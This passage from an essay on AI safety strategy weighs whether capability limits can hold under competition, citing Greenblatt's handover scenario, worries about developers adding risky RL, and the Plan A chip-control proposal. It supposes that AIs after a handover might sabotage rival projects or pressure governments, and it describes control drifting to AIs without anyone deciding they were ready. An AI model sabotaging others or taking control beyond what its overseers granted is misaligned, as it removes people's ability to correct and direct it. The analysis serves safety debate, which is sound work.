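A patient who wants a cure is satisfied when the medicine works, but a company that wants to outcompete its rivals, or an army that wants to win a war, needs to be better than someone else. If both sides have expert-level AI, each can gain from something stronger, and the sufficiency claim implies no level at which this ends. People may be able to get almost everything they want for its own sake without wildly superhuman AI, but they can't get an advantage over rivals who have it.

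This matters for safety as well as for profit. Greenblatt says in the Redwood post that whoever manages the risks probably has to stay ahead of rival projects, perhaps far ahead if attacking is easier than defending. After a handover, the AIs might give competitors their alignment methods, persuade governments to restrain those competitors, or sabotage them. If none of that worked, the AIs would have to outrace the competitors by building more capable successors, and the leading project could end up with the systems it had hoped to do without.

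Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs could cope with this. If the handover starts well, he gives them perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead. But he is assuming that the AIs are trustworthy and wise enough to begin with, and getting such AIs is the difficult part.

### Would developers stop there?

Leong worried in 2024 that if researchers reached some level of capability without RL, somebody would then add RL and go further. The worry is serious because a better base model tries powerful strategies more often, which gives RL more to strengthen. Safer ways to build capable models would therefore also make the dangerous kind of RL easier for anyone who wanted to use it, including someone who stole the model.

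In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant argued that it "barely matters" if developers adopt a risky method well after AIs have made human researchers obsolete. This is presumably because safer AIs will by then have had time to do the safety research that people would otherwise have had to do. On this view, developers need to rely on safer methods only until that point. Another participant gave a probability above 90% that imitation, a little RL and readable reasoning would get AI that far, provided that companies were cautious enough and weren't racing too hard.

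Companies released the first models trained with large amounts of RL on results later that year, before finding out how far safer methods could go. AIs were nowhere near replacing human researchers then, and METR did not think that even GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. This is strong evidence that companies won't push safer methods to their limit when a riskier method gives better results sooner. It doesn't refute the 90% estimate, because nobody has pushed the safer methods that far.

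Greenblatt and Larsen are also pessimistic about companies, which they expect to keep increasing their AIs' capabilities past the minimum handoff level while delaying the handover because it sounds more frightening. Control would then pass to the AIs gradually, as people became too slow to follow events, without anyone having decided that the AIs were ready. The pauses in RL at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show that developers will sometimes stop for a few weeks after an alarming incident, but permanently giving up a kind of capability would be a much bigger step.

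Outside pressure might achieve more. In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the agreement as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs that do AI research produce better AIs faster and faster. Even with the slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would be in paid work. These numbers come from a scenario, so they aren't evidence that people could have this much without superintelligence, but they show how much the AI Futures Project expects from systems below that level.

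The agreement would work mainly by controlling chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would let factories sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the plan estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of them, leaving 15,000 unaccounted for in every million.

Whether the missing chips matter depends on how efficiently someone could use them. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, so the plan should restrict what they publish or tell each other. Someone pointed out in reply that the plan includes significant attempts to slow research on algorithms. Someone who helped write the plan objected that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public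 to judge the risks. A commenter asked how the deal would survive if both governments learned of such an algorithm and could run it in secret. The critic had no real answer, except that a delay would leave more time for something unexpected to help.

One contributor to the project preferred a variant that limits the supply of chips but lets research on algorithms continue, and thought that in many cases it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Others want an international halt until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Aguirre notes that humanity has decided against other powerful technologies, including advanced bioweapons. But bioweapons were never a way to get rich. Inspections also matter, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them.

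All of these proposals limit capability or the resources behind it, and none relies mainly on banning a kind of training. That makes sense if the necessity claim might be false, because a limit on capability works whichever method developers use. Training methods are also harder to inspect. Much of the computing in RL goes into generating the model's attempts, which from outside a data centre looks much like serving customers. An inspector with access to the code could see that a developer was rewarding results, but would have to recognise inhuman strategies to tell whether the training was teaching them.
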